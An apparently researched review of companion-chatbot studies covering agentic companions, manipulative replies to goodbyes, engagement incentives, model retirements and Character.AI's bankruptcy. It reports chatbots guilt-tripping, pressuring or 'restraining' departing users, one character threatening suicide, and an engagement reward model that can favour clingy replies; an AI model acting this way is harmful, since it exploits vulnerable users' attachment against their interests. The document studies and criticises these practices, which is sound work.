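The idea combines two separate properties of praise. Praise can depend on what the recipient did, and its source can be free to give or withhold it. A chess program's rating of a move depends on the move, but nobody thinks the program chooses whether to be kind. The Japanese brain-scanning study of sincere praise and flattery supports the view that earning praise matters, but does not show that the praise must come from a free agent.

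Rubin's group found that people rated replies higher when they were labelled as human. This comes closer to testing the effect of freedom, but the label also changes what people believe about the writer's feelings, effort and understanding. People also don't need a human source to value a reply. Wenger and colleagues and Ovsyannikova and colleagues both found that people could rate an AI's replies above human ones even when they knew the source.

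A meta-analysis by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, supports the same point. It pooled 146 studies that compared human partners with artificial ones, including robots and virtual characters, that performed equally well. In the table, Hedges' g is the difference between the average scores for the two kinds of partner, measured in standard deviations. A negative value means a lower score for the artificial partner.

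| Response to the partner | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency attributed to it | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
| Responsibility attributed to it | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| Likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Rapport, empathy and similar qualities | −0.16 | −0.40 to 0.09 | 17 |
| Satisfaction with the interaction | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 | 19 |
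| Self-disclosure to it | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |

People attribute less agency to artificial partners than to human ones, but on average they confide in both about equally and are about equally satisfied. The agency gap was very large in face-to-face encounters (g = −1.25) and smaller when people interacted through a computer (g = −0.37). The second figure is more relevant to chatbots, but it comes from seven studies and is compatible with anything from a large gap to none.

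So a partner can be rewarding without seeming to have as much agency as a person. Agency might still add to the reward, and averages from different studies cannot rule that out. None of these experiments tested the claim directly. To do that, researchers could tell everyone that they are talking to an AI, then separately vary whether its praise depends on the user's work and whether it seems to decide for itself when to comment.

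### Companions that run on a timer

Some newer companions keep running between conversations. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) call them agentic AI companions in *A Life of Its Own*, which examines 12 open-source projects. Four were companions, four were assistants that used similar mechanisms, and the rest were components or fell between the two groups.

A timer, often called a heartbeat, wakes the model, as in some apps that send unprompted messages. The software gives the model its stored files and a set of options or tools. The model writes what it will do, and the software carries this out and may save a record. For example, a companion called pulse can explore, create something, contact the user or rest. Even if it rests, the software saves an episode with a short note. The model receives this at later wake-ups, so the companion can mention a quiet afternoon the next day.

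Another project, dylan-heartbeat, also writes diary entries, which cover the times it decided not to message the user. The researchers found no code that passes these entries back to the model, so the entries appear to have no effect on what it later writes. The two kinds of record could look the same to a user.

Sentient, an assistant, may spend an idle afternoon merging duplicate notes and resolving contradictions in what it has stored about the user. The companion uses a similar mechanism, but its instructions ask for a story about itself. The instructions for Miru, another companion, describe a long absence as a possible sign of coldness, and its software adjusts numbers that represent Miru's mood and the user's.

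Ordinary code may also produce what looks like willpower or tact. If a user declines a game in the companion N.E.K.O, the program waits longer before the next invitation. The assistant GAIA has only a written instruction not to repeat an offer, and the model might not follow it. Miru keeps notes on the relationship, including how the user responded to earlier messages. Users cannot tell from the conversation which of these methods a chatbot uses.

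Feng and colleagues read the code without running it, so they know what the systems should do but not how they behave in practice. They also could not inspect commercial products, which may work differently.

### Owners who know how it works

The team also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own agentic companions. Nine described the AI as a romantic partner. Six had no programming experience before they started.

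One user had briefly mentioned her regret about a school she had not attended. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion searched the school's website, which moved her. She said she had programmed the wake-up, but the search was "something he decided at that moment".

Her account is partly right. She had not told the software to look up the school, and the choice of activity came from the model's output. But that output depended on her earlier remark, her instructions and patterns the model had learned in training. She did not choose the activity, but that does not show that the companion wanted to do it. Feng and colleagues conclude that people perceive autonomy where the set-up leaves a decision to the model.

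This perception affected what the owners built. One created a file for her companion's wishes after she began to see it as a partner. The woman whose companion looked up the school worked hard to connect an email account so that it could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. It used the account only a few times, but she did not regret the effort. Another deleted much of her system prompt, the standing instructions she had written, after her companion objected that they were too controlling.

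None of these users gave up control entirely. One required confirmation before her companion spent money. Another restricted hers to reading files after it had changed some on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. A third stopped using her system for a while after its personality no longer seemed familiar and repairs had failed.

The researchers recruited people who already had lasting relationships with their companions, so the sample would not have included anyone who built a timer, saw how it worked and lost interest. The interviews show that people can understand the technology and still have a strong sense of another being, but they don't show how often this happens.

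### Telling users that it is an AI

Labelling a partner as an AI weakens the effect somewhat. In the experiments by Kleinert and colleagues, people who believed their partner was an AI rated their closeness at 3.72, compared with 4.17 among those who believed it was human, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Closeness still rose during the conversation by about 1.0 point with the AI label, compared with 1.2 with the human label.

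Reminders in a companion app would probably have less effect than the label in the experiment, which changed what people believed about who was writing. Someone who has downloaded a companion app usually knows already that a chatbot is writing. Li and colleagues told all their participants that the chatbot was an AI, and its expressions of sadness still made people more sympathetic. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes users who know that the chatbot is a program and still attribute intentions to it.

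A label saying "this is an AI" is more useful where users may be confused. Linky lets people chat with both human users and AI characters, and its notifications do not clearly distinguish the two, so a label there would give users new information.

None of these studies tested repeated reminders in a relationship that had lasted months. More specific information might work better than a general label. Feng and colleagues suggest showing users which behaviours the code enforces, which depend on instructions to the model and which are defaults. An app could also show, beside a diary entry, when the software wrote it and whether anything happened in the period it describes.

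### Claims about an inner life

These studies do not try to establish whether any of these systems has experiences, but much of what the design implies can still be judged. If a chatbot's diary describes a walk by the sea, no walk took place, whatever may be going on inside the model. If pulse reports that it woke at three o'clock and chose to rest, its records can confirm that.

"I missed you" is harder to assess because no record of the software's activity could show whether it is true. Training and persona instructions make the sentence likely whether or not the system feels anything, so it is poor evidence either way. A company that has its characters say such things encourages users to believe something it has no good way to support.

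Design can change these beliefs. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment that followed people over several weeks. More relationship-seeking AI scored higher on perceived understanding, which included the feeling that the AI was aware of the user's thoughts and feelings. In the counselling experiment, students who saw the woman's photograph found the counsellor more authentic when it described its own suffering than when it kept to the facts, although the researchers had written every line in advance.

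## Constant availability: instant replies, unprompted messages and resistance to goodbyes

To talk to a friend, someone has to find a time when the friend is awake, free and willing, and the friend will expect some attention in return. A companion chatbot removes these conditions. It replies within seconds at any hour, and the user can talk for an hour without asking it anything. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, lists availability as a feature of objects, pets and AI companions, but not of other people. Unlike a pet, a chatbot can also discuss the user's problems, such as an argument with a boss.

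### When a reply always comes

Instant replies matter most when a feeling is urgent, because someone who wakes in a panic may feel much worse by the time a friend sees the message. Not being turned away matters more to people who have often been rejected, and HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* lists "little risk of social rejection" as one attraction. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) adds that users need not worry about annoying the chatbot by contacting it too often. Someone who keeps talking about the same break-up could reasonably worry about annoying a friend.

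Isolated people probably gain the most from constant availability. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes typical Replika users as people who have few friends offline, live in small towns or are going through a hard time, such as a death in the family. In earlier interviews with 14 Replika users, some said they kept the app open while they worked, and others said they talked to it over lunch or before bed.

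Evidence about how companion chatbots affect users in a crisis is limited. In a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped to stop them from taking their own lives. Nobody can check what would have happened without it, but even a small true share would matter in a product with millions of users. However, audits have found that companion apps often respond badly to messages about depression or self-harm, which makes their immediate replies less useful in an emergency.

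Constant availability removes many of the reasons why conversations end. When two people talk, one of them eventually gets tired or has something else to do. The sociologists Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks showed in 1973 that people then close the conversation in stages. One says something like "well, anyway", which gives the other a chance to raise anything still unsaid, and if nothing comes up they exchange goodbyes. With a chatbot, only the user needs to stop, and the model may answer each attempt to end the conversation with another question.

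*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) gives examples from 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI. One man told his companion that he felt down, and after a few exchanges he felt better. The conversation could naturally have ended there, but the chatbot then asked him to describe the feeling further and added, "I've got all the time for you." Another participant said that her companion "always followed up". Ending a message with a question is also an ordinary way to show interest, so these examples do not show that anyone designed the chatbots to prolong conversations.

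Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that an AI companion may persist indefinitely, so the user has to decide to end the relationship. They quote a Replika user who realised that the companion's existence depended on their conversations and worried about what would happen to it if they could no longer talk. Building in an ending might not help, because children in the 1990s were upset when their Tamagotchis, pocket-sized digital pets, died of neglect. Some Tamagotchis instead left to live with a partner, which Knox and colleagues suggest might be a kinder model. They present these ideas as hypotheses and did not test them.

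### Devices that bring users back

Rauh and colleagues found that all five apps in their audit encouraged users to return regularly, a dark pattern that games researchers call "playing by appointment". The techniques apps use to do this differ in how predictable the reward is.

| Device | Where the audit found it | When the reward comes |
|---|---|---|
| Daily in-app currency | Replika, Linky, Paradot | Fixed: the first visit each day |
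| Relationship levels | Replika, Linky, Paradot | Mostly fixed: after enough qualifying actions, though Paradot sometimes raised the level without explanation |
| Card draws and slot machines | Linky | Random |
| Unprompted messages | Several apps, most heavily Linky | Hard for the user to predict |
| Worry after an absence | Several apps | Predictable trigger, variable wording |

When a reward becomes available at set times, animals mostly work for it as the time approaches. When it comes after an unpredictable number of attempts, they work fast and steadily. If people respond similarly, daily coins give users a reason to open an app once and leave, while a random draw gives them a reason to try again immediately.

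Suppose, for illustration, that each draw has a 5% chance of producing a rare card. Users need 20 draws on average to get one, but about 36% will still have nothing after 20, and their next draw is no more likely to succeed than their first. The user never reaches an obvious stopping point. By the prediction-error rule, a win also stays surprising however long the user plays.

Apps can use one design feature to reinforce another. Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for turning on notifications. Linky also displays its daily rewards on the subscription screen, so users who come for free coins see what they could buy. It sends dozens of notifications a day, many of them sexually suggestive, and users must change at least four settings on two screens to stop them.

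Notifications written in a companion's voice put social pressure on users in a way that rewards such as coins do not. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants visited her boyfriend's city, her AI companion sent messages asking why she was "with a person and not me right now". Another participant thought the platform was probably nudging her to chat, but also that her companion might be afraid of being ignored.

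No published experiment seems to have measured how much more often people open a companion app because of daily coin rewards or worried-sounding messages. Companies could easily measure this by turning off one of these features for some users and comparing them with the rest.

### What apps reply to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp studied the moment when a user tries to leave, because a goodbye clearly signals an intention to stop. A preliminary study of three apps found that nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving, and were more likely to after longer conversations. Most users left without saying goodbye, so an app's reply to a goodbye can affect only a minority of departures.

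The team audited Replika, Character.AI, Chai, PolyBuzz, Talkie and a wellbeing app called Flourish. GPT-4o played the user, although the abstract refers to "real farewells". After the app replied to four messages, the researchers sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", chosen at random from a prepared list, and recorded the response. They collected 200 responses from each app and used new accounts or fresh conversations to stop earlier chats from affecting the results. Two of the researchers judged whether each response was manipulative.

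Responses were manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and 0% on Flourish. Excluding Flourish, 374 of 1,000 responses (37.4%) were manipulative.

| Category | What the reply does | Share of the 374 |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% |
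| Pressure to respond | Presses the user to answer a question | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something to gain by staying | 16% |
| Restraint | Suggests that the user cannot leave without permission | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Continues as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so some responses must fit more than one category. The largest category is also the most debatable, since a friend might say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. Without that category, 246 of the 1,000 responses would still count as manipulative. Fifty of them included restraint, such as a character grabbing the user's wrist.

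These rates are better evidence of what users are likely to encounter than of what companies intended. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a character written as possessive will probably object when a user leaves. The researchers say they do not know whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or some other source. Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without objecting.

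### How long people stayed, and why

The team then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. In the main experiment, 1,161 US adults talked for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a chatbot built on GPT-4. The software then told them their required time was over and asked them to send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

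In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that behaved that way. The neutral reply was slightly colder in this version. The table combines results from both experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
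| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which comes at the point in a human conversation when people raise whatever is still unsaid. The paper's headline result is that these tactics increased engagement, measured in messages, up to 14 times. That ratio is large partly because people who received the neutral reply sent almost no messages. In absolute terms, the best tactic gained about three messages and 80 seconds.

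Many of the extra messages were attempts to leave politely. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants wrote again after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied politely. One reassured Jessie that it had been "more than enough". Others were less gentle. One who had received the emotional-neglect reply wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

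Participants also rated how they felt just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped to explain why the promise of one more thing kept them in the chat. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, a pattern consistent with people sending a quick complaint and leaving. Guilt and expected enjoyment explained none of the increase.

A further experiment with 1,160 people compared the "one more thing" reply with a neutral one after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The "one more thing" reply kept people in the conversation longer, and it worked equally well after both durations. Curiosity was 15 to 18 points higher on a 100-point scale, but expected enjoyment was about 57 with either reply. This resembles the gap between wanting and liking, although curiosity about one unfinished sentence is much weaker than a craving.

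This is some of the best evidence so far for exploitation in the harmful sense, because the app gains time that people do not expect to enjoy. But the harm in the experiment is tiny, and the software had told participants to say goodbye, so some may have been happy to carry on. They had also known Jessie for only 15 minutes, so the experiment cannot rule out that guilt affects people in longer relationships. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for two years might find "I exist solely for you" much harder to ignore.

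De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation that relies on fear of missing out. In his own results, however, readers rated all five replies, including the one that used fear of missing out, as more manipulative than the neutral reply, though that one did not make them any keener to quit. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of the research, also reports that suspecting manipulation weakens the effect of curiosity. Users may notice more than he suggests but not mind enough to leave.

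### Leaving for good

Rauh and colleagues tested a more final goodbye than ending a conversation for the night. They told each of their five characters that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!" Replika and Linky asked for a reason. HiWaifu's character made a mildly guilt-inducing remark and walked away, and Paradot sent only a picture of the character with a blank expression. With only one message per app, the test can't establish how the apps usually respond.

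Chen and Hiniker show how such replies affect people who already care about the character. They interviewed 16 people for about an hour each, and 13 also shared parts of their chat histories. The participants came from seven countries, and all had started their AI relationships between the ages of 18 and 25. Some used companion apps such as Replika and Kindroid, and others had relationships with ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

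One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support. She said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". When she logged in again years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her. A man who tried to leave Kindroid went back because the animated characters waved and moved their mouths when they spoke. Another participant's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments. She used up her free daily messages winning him back and then had to pay for more.

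In the most serious case, a woman tried to break up with a character on Character.AI, and it replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it was not a person, but the threat frightened her and put her off trying another AI relationship. Another user had based the character on someone with a mental illness in a book the woman had not read, so the threat may have come from the character's description.

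Chen and Hiniker conclude that AI companions are "designed to hold on tightly to their users". They call the designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns", interfaces that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships to get them to act in the product's interests instead of their own. The interviews are good evidence that people experience the chatbots this way, but not that companies planned it, because the researchers saw only conversations, not the instructions or training behind them. Some of the users had also posted publicly about their relationships, so their experiences may be more intense than most. Six of the 16 relationships had ended, so some users do manage to leave.

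The chatbots did not always discourage users from seeing other people. When the woman with the exam said she wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that it might be good for her, then added, "But until then, you always have me."

### When the company changes the companion

The company behind a chatbot can alter the model or close the service, even if the chatbot promises always to be there. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could access sexual content. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had reciprocated users' sexual advances the day before now replied, "let's change the subject". Some users described heartbreak, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24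 March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

De Freitas and Castelo's group analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Software classified an average of 23 posts a day as negative before the change and 141 after it. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60 a day, because people were posting much more. The share of negative posts went up by 11 percentage points but barely changed over the same weeks of 2022. It also did not rise after another Replika update that June.

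The posts show distress, but not necessarily grief. After the change, the software detected sadness more often than any other emotion, but its lead over anger, fear and surprise was not statistically significant. Some of the anger was probably an ordinary reaction to losing something people had paid for.

A survey by the same group separates the two reactions better. It asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing their companion and several other things. They expected to mourn the companion more than a favourite brand (64 against 47 on a 100-point scale) but less than a pet (75). Yet they expected to be no more disappointed than if they lost their favourite app or car. The companion therefore seems to matter to them in a way that ordinary products do not. The participants were probably keener than most users, because the group recruited them through Replika's official forums with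 the chief executive's help. They were also predicting their feelings about an imagined loss.

General assistants can provoke the same reaction. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model and cut off most users' access to the old one. Thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes an analysis of 1,482 of their posts, which found that users experienced the loss much like the death of a friend. People who join a protest are likely to feel more strongly than other users, so the posts are weak evidence of how common such grief was.

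OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying customers. According to The Guardian, it announced in January 2026 that it would permanently retire the model on 13 February, the day before Valentine's Day, which gave users two weeks to prepare. Some could copy their companion's memories and quirks to another model, such as Claude, but told the newspaper that nothing compared to GPT-4o. They had apparently lost the model's manner, which a file of memories does not contain.

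A 2026 paper by De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues compares users' reactions to the Replika and GPT-5 changes. Both changes caused a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and wrote more often as if the companion itself had gone. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to long for the old version. The comparison cannot establish that attachment caused the distress, because people who were already struggling may have been the most likely to become attached.

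When the Soulmate app closed in 2023, a man called Mike lost Anne, the companion he had created there. "I hope she can come back," he told Jaime Banks, as Scientific American reported. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) predicts that such losses will become more frequent as new rules require companies to protect vulnerable users, and notes that no platform has deliberately designed an ending. Protective changes can also cause harm, as when a change to Replika meant to protect children left some adults in crisis.

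Updates might also affect how secure people feel while their companion is still running. In attachment theory, people can become anxious when someone they rely on responds inconsistently, and they then seek more closeness and reassurance. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* suggests that abrupt updates could have this effect. If so, some users might check in more often. This is still a hypothesis, because the studies of Replika and GPT-5 measured reactions to a change, not whether users became lastingly anxious. Some of that worry would also be realistic, since OpenAI restored GPT-4o once and then withdrew it for good about six months later.

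## How revenue and engagement targets shape the chatbot

A company's decisions about its companion chatbot depend partly on how it makes money, which is mainly through subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. Every reply from a language model uses computing power that the company has to pay for, while showing someone another social media post costs almost nothing. Companion app companies may therefore have less reason to prolong conversations than social media companies have to keep people scrolling, although critics often assume that all three sources of income push them to make conversations as long as possible.

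### What each source of income rewards

| Source of income | What brings in more money | Effect of an extra hour of chat on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Flat-rate subscription | More subscribers who stay for longer | Negative, unless it makes the user more likely to renew |
| Advertising | More adverts seen | Positive only if the adverts earn more than the replies cost |
| In-app purchases | More purchases, or larger ones | Positive if the hour leads to a large enough purchase |

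Suppose a subscriber pays $10 a month and her conversations cost the company $3 in computing, which leaves $7. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, she has a 90% chance of still paying in the second month, an 81% chance in the third, and so on. Her expected value to the company is:

7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 7 / 0.10 = $70

If the company reduces monthly cancellations to 8%, her value rises to 7 / 0.08 = $87.50. The drop of two percentage points makes each new subscriber worth 25% more at the same price. This calculation leaves out app-store fees and the cost of attracting her, and it assumes a constant cancellation rate. It still shows why a subscription business would care about anything that makes people reluctant to leave, such as a character they have spent months developing.

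If she starts having longer conversations and the computing cost of serving her rises to $4, her value falls to $60 at a 10% cancellation rate. The company gains from the longer conversations only if they bring the cancellation rate below about 8.6%. A flat-rate seller's most profitable customer is therefore someone who keeps renewing but rarely uses the app. Companies still can't ignore use, because someone who has stopped opening an app will probably cancel it soon.

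Advertising is closer to the social media model, since more time in the app means more adverts. But the adverts have to earn more than the replies cost, and computing costs rise with every conversation, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

In-app purchases set no fixed limit on what one person can spend. A user who buys $100 of in-app currency in a month brings in as much revenue as ten subscribers who each pay $10. The company earns the most when a user badly wants something at a particular moment, such as another card draw or more messages in the middle of an argument. One example is the interviewee who paid for more messages after her AI boyfriend blocked her.

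### Character.AI's two hours a day

Character.AI had more engagement than most apps. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, said in a sworn court declaration in October 2026 that it had about 12 million monthly users and that active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. The day before, the company had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision.

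The revenue figures are from the declaration, as reported in Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026). The spending figures are from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays reporting on the same document by the news site 404 Media. The last column of the table shows each amount divided by 12 million users.

| Item | Per month | Per monthly user |
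|---|---|---|
| Subscription revenue, August 2026 | $2.8 million | $0.23 |
| Advertising revenue, August 2026 | $2.5 million | $0.21 |
| Computing, average for January to August 2026 | $7.0 million | $0.58 |
| Salaries and benefits, same period | $2.5 million | $0.21 |

The company earned $5.3 million in August, its highest monthly total up to then, but this was less than its average monthly computing bill. Its operating loss was about $8–9 million a month, and it would probably still have lost one or two million a month if computing had been free.

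The company had already cut its average computing costs from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million in 2025. Adams wrote that it had moved to cheaper chips, reduced its staff and switched from developing its own models to adapting models with openly available weights. It also introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Monthly advertising revenue grew fivefold in 13 months, but from only $0.5 million.

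The main weakness seems to have been that few people paid. If subscribers paid about $10 a month, $2.8 million would mean roughly 280,000 subscribers, or 2% of monthly users. Replika reported in 2023 that a quarter of its active users were paying subscribers. The figure of two hours a day may be out of date, because Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in late 2025, and Rijo notes that the declaration does not specify whether the average predates that change.

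Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, treats the company's bankruptcy as a sign of trouble for AI businesses generally. One company is weak evidence for that, particularly one with Character.AI's legal problems. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", and that several families have sued, alleging that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app. However, Koebler reports that the company itself described the business as unsustainable even without the legal costs.

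Chai AI, a competitor of Character.AI, appears to earn more. In July 2026 it announced annual recurring revenue of $100 million (Chai AI, 2026), compared with about $64 million a year for Character.AI at its August rate. Chai AI reported this figure itself, and it does not show whether the company makes a profit. The bankruptcy shows that a company can hold people's attention for hours and still lose money on them, but it does not rule out a profitable companion app.

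### Who gets the conversations

The sale of Character.AI has also led to a dispute over what users told its characters. The company offered buyers the app along with its users' accounts and chat histories. Rijo (2026), in *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*, reports that the states wanted a privacy ombudsman involved before any sale. They also set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its data. In *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026), Rijo found that the template contract the company filed on 5 November included none of these conditions.

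On 14 November, Character.AI selected Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm registered in Delaware the day before, to make the opening bid of $10 million. It asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes the contract the two companies signed. Character.AI's promises in the contract about user consent and age checks lapse when the sale closes, and the buyer does not commit to any privacy or safety rules after that.

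Hong (2026) writes in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that Character.AI planned to auction private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with internal risk scores for users it had flagged. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the plan. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the sale would break the law and that Character.AI had promised users it would not sell their data.

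Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney won a separate licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company disputed that it was selling user data "to a data buyer". It said the data would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and chat histories, and that no under-18s' accounts would be transferred. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026.

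Excluding those accounts addresses much of the objection about children, but perhaps not all of it. The attorneys general also objected to the sale of chats that users wrote when they were minors. Someone who confided in a character at 16 and is now 19 has an adult's account, so the company's statement may not protect those conversations.

Deleting the chat histories would protect users' privacy from a buyer that has made few promises, but it would also erase what the characters appear to know about those users. After the Replika and GPT-4o changes, some users might rather have a stranger own their conversations than lose them, though others would surely want the choice. The winning bid is about $2.70 per monthly user, but it also covers the brand, the app and the models, so it isn't a price for the conversations alone.

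### From a business target to a reply

Revenue and engagement targets can shape a chatbot through product decisions, even if no one trains the model on them. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked documents about a Meta project to have chatbots send people follow-up messages, partly to retain users. Meta told the publication that a chatbot would send a follow-up only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and only if the user had sent at least five messages. Meta presumably set that minimum because it expected people who had sent more messages to be more likely to return.

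XiaoIce, a social chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014, had a target that its developers described openly. Li Zhou, Jianfeng Gao, Di Li and Heung-Yeung Shum explained in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that they measured success by conversation turns per session, or CPS:

CPS = total number of turns / number of sessions

XiaoIce averaged 23 turns per session, where a turn is one message from the user and one reply. The XiaoIce team took a higher number to mean that people were more engaged, whereas for a customer-service chatbot, 23 turns might mean that it had failed to solve the problem. Individual sessions could still have varied widely in length, since sessions of 4, 10 and 55 turns also average 23.

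The team wanted to maximise expected conversation turns per session (CPS) over the long term. They added practical skills even though these would shorten some conversations by helping users get things done faster, because they expected the skills to attract more users and strengthen the emotional bond. So even a company that counts turns may have reasons to let a conversation end. But a long conversation raises CPS whether the user is enjoying it or has nobody else to talk to.

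### Chai's reward model

Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app, trained a reward model on signs that users would keep chatting. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and a test of it on real users. The paper is an unusually clear public account of how an engagement target shapes a chatbot's replies.

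The team started with a version of GPT-J, an openly available language model with six billion parameters, that had been further trained on novels and other literature. Training on ordinary dialogue had made the replies bland. They then labelled replies in the app's existing conversations without asking anyone to rate them. One rule counted a reply as engaging if the user went on to send a certain number of messages. Another counted it as engaging if the user had not pressed the button that generates a different reply.

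A much smaller model, GPT-2, learned to predict these labels from the recent conversation and served as the reward model. In the finished system, GPT-J drafted four replies to each message, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the highest-scoring one. This method left GPT-J unchanged, whereas the preference training behind most chatbots adjusts the model that writes the replies.

Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned new users to different versions of the system and followed them for 30 days. The table compares chatbots using three different reward models with a chatbot that had no reward model.

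| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users were normally still active on day 30, the best version would raise that to about 13%. The abstract mentions increases in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest increase in the paper's tables is about 51%.

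Predicting whether people would keep chatting lengthened conversations more than six times as much as predicting whether they would reject a reply, but it raised retention only half as much. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, the pattern fits the subscription example, in which a company gains more from keeping a customer than from lengthening her conversations.

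The team also had to weigh engagement against cost. Choosing from eight drafts instead of four made conversations about 7% longer but doubled the cost of generating them. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay by 6%. The researchers kept four drafts in later experiments as a compromise between quality, cost and speed.

### What the labels leave out

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people chat for longer and come back more often when they find the replies captivating. That is reasonable for many conversations, but they did not measure whether users felt better or worse, slept less or saw less of their friends. They also did not analyse which kinds of reply the reward model scored higher.

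The labelling rule can favour replies that keep users from leaving. If a user writes "I'm off to bed" and the chatbot answers "Sleep well!", the conversation normally ends there, so the rule marks the reply as a failure. If the chatbot instead answers "Wait, there's something I have to tell you", the user will probably write back, and the reply has a better chance of counting as a success. The user's message would count in the reply's favour even if it only repeated the goodbye, as many people's messages did in De Freitas's experiments.

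This is an inference about the rule, and there is some evidence against assuming it shaped the app. In the same team's audit of replies to goodbyes, only Flourish had a lower rate of manipulation than Chai. Chai may have used a different system by then. Combining the two labels might also discourage clingy replies, since users can reject one by asking for another.

A target that sounds more sensible, such as whether the user comes back the next day, can cause a similar problem. Suppose a woman who has just moved to a new city tells her companion chatbot that a colleague has invited her to dinner and she is nervous about going. The chatbot drafts two replies. The probabilities for what follows each reply are invented for this example.

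| Draft reply | She opens the app tomorrow | She makes a friend this month |
|---|---|---|
| "Go for an hour. You can always leave early." | 50% | 30% |
| "Stay in with me. I've been saving a story for you." | 70% | 10% |

The reward model is trained only on the middle column, so it scores the second reply higher. A filter for dangerous content would probably not block that reply, because nothing in it is abusive or false enough.

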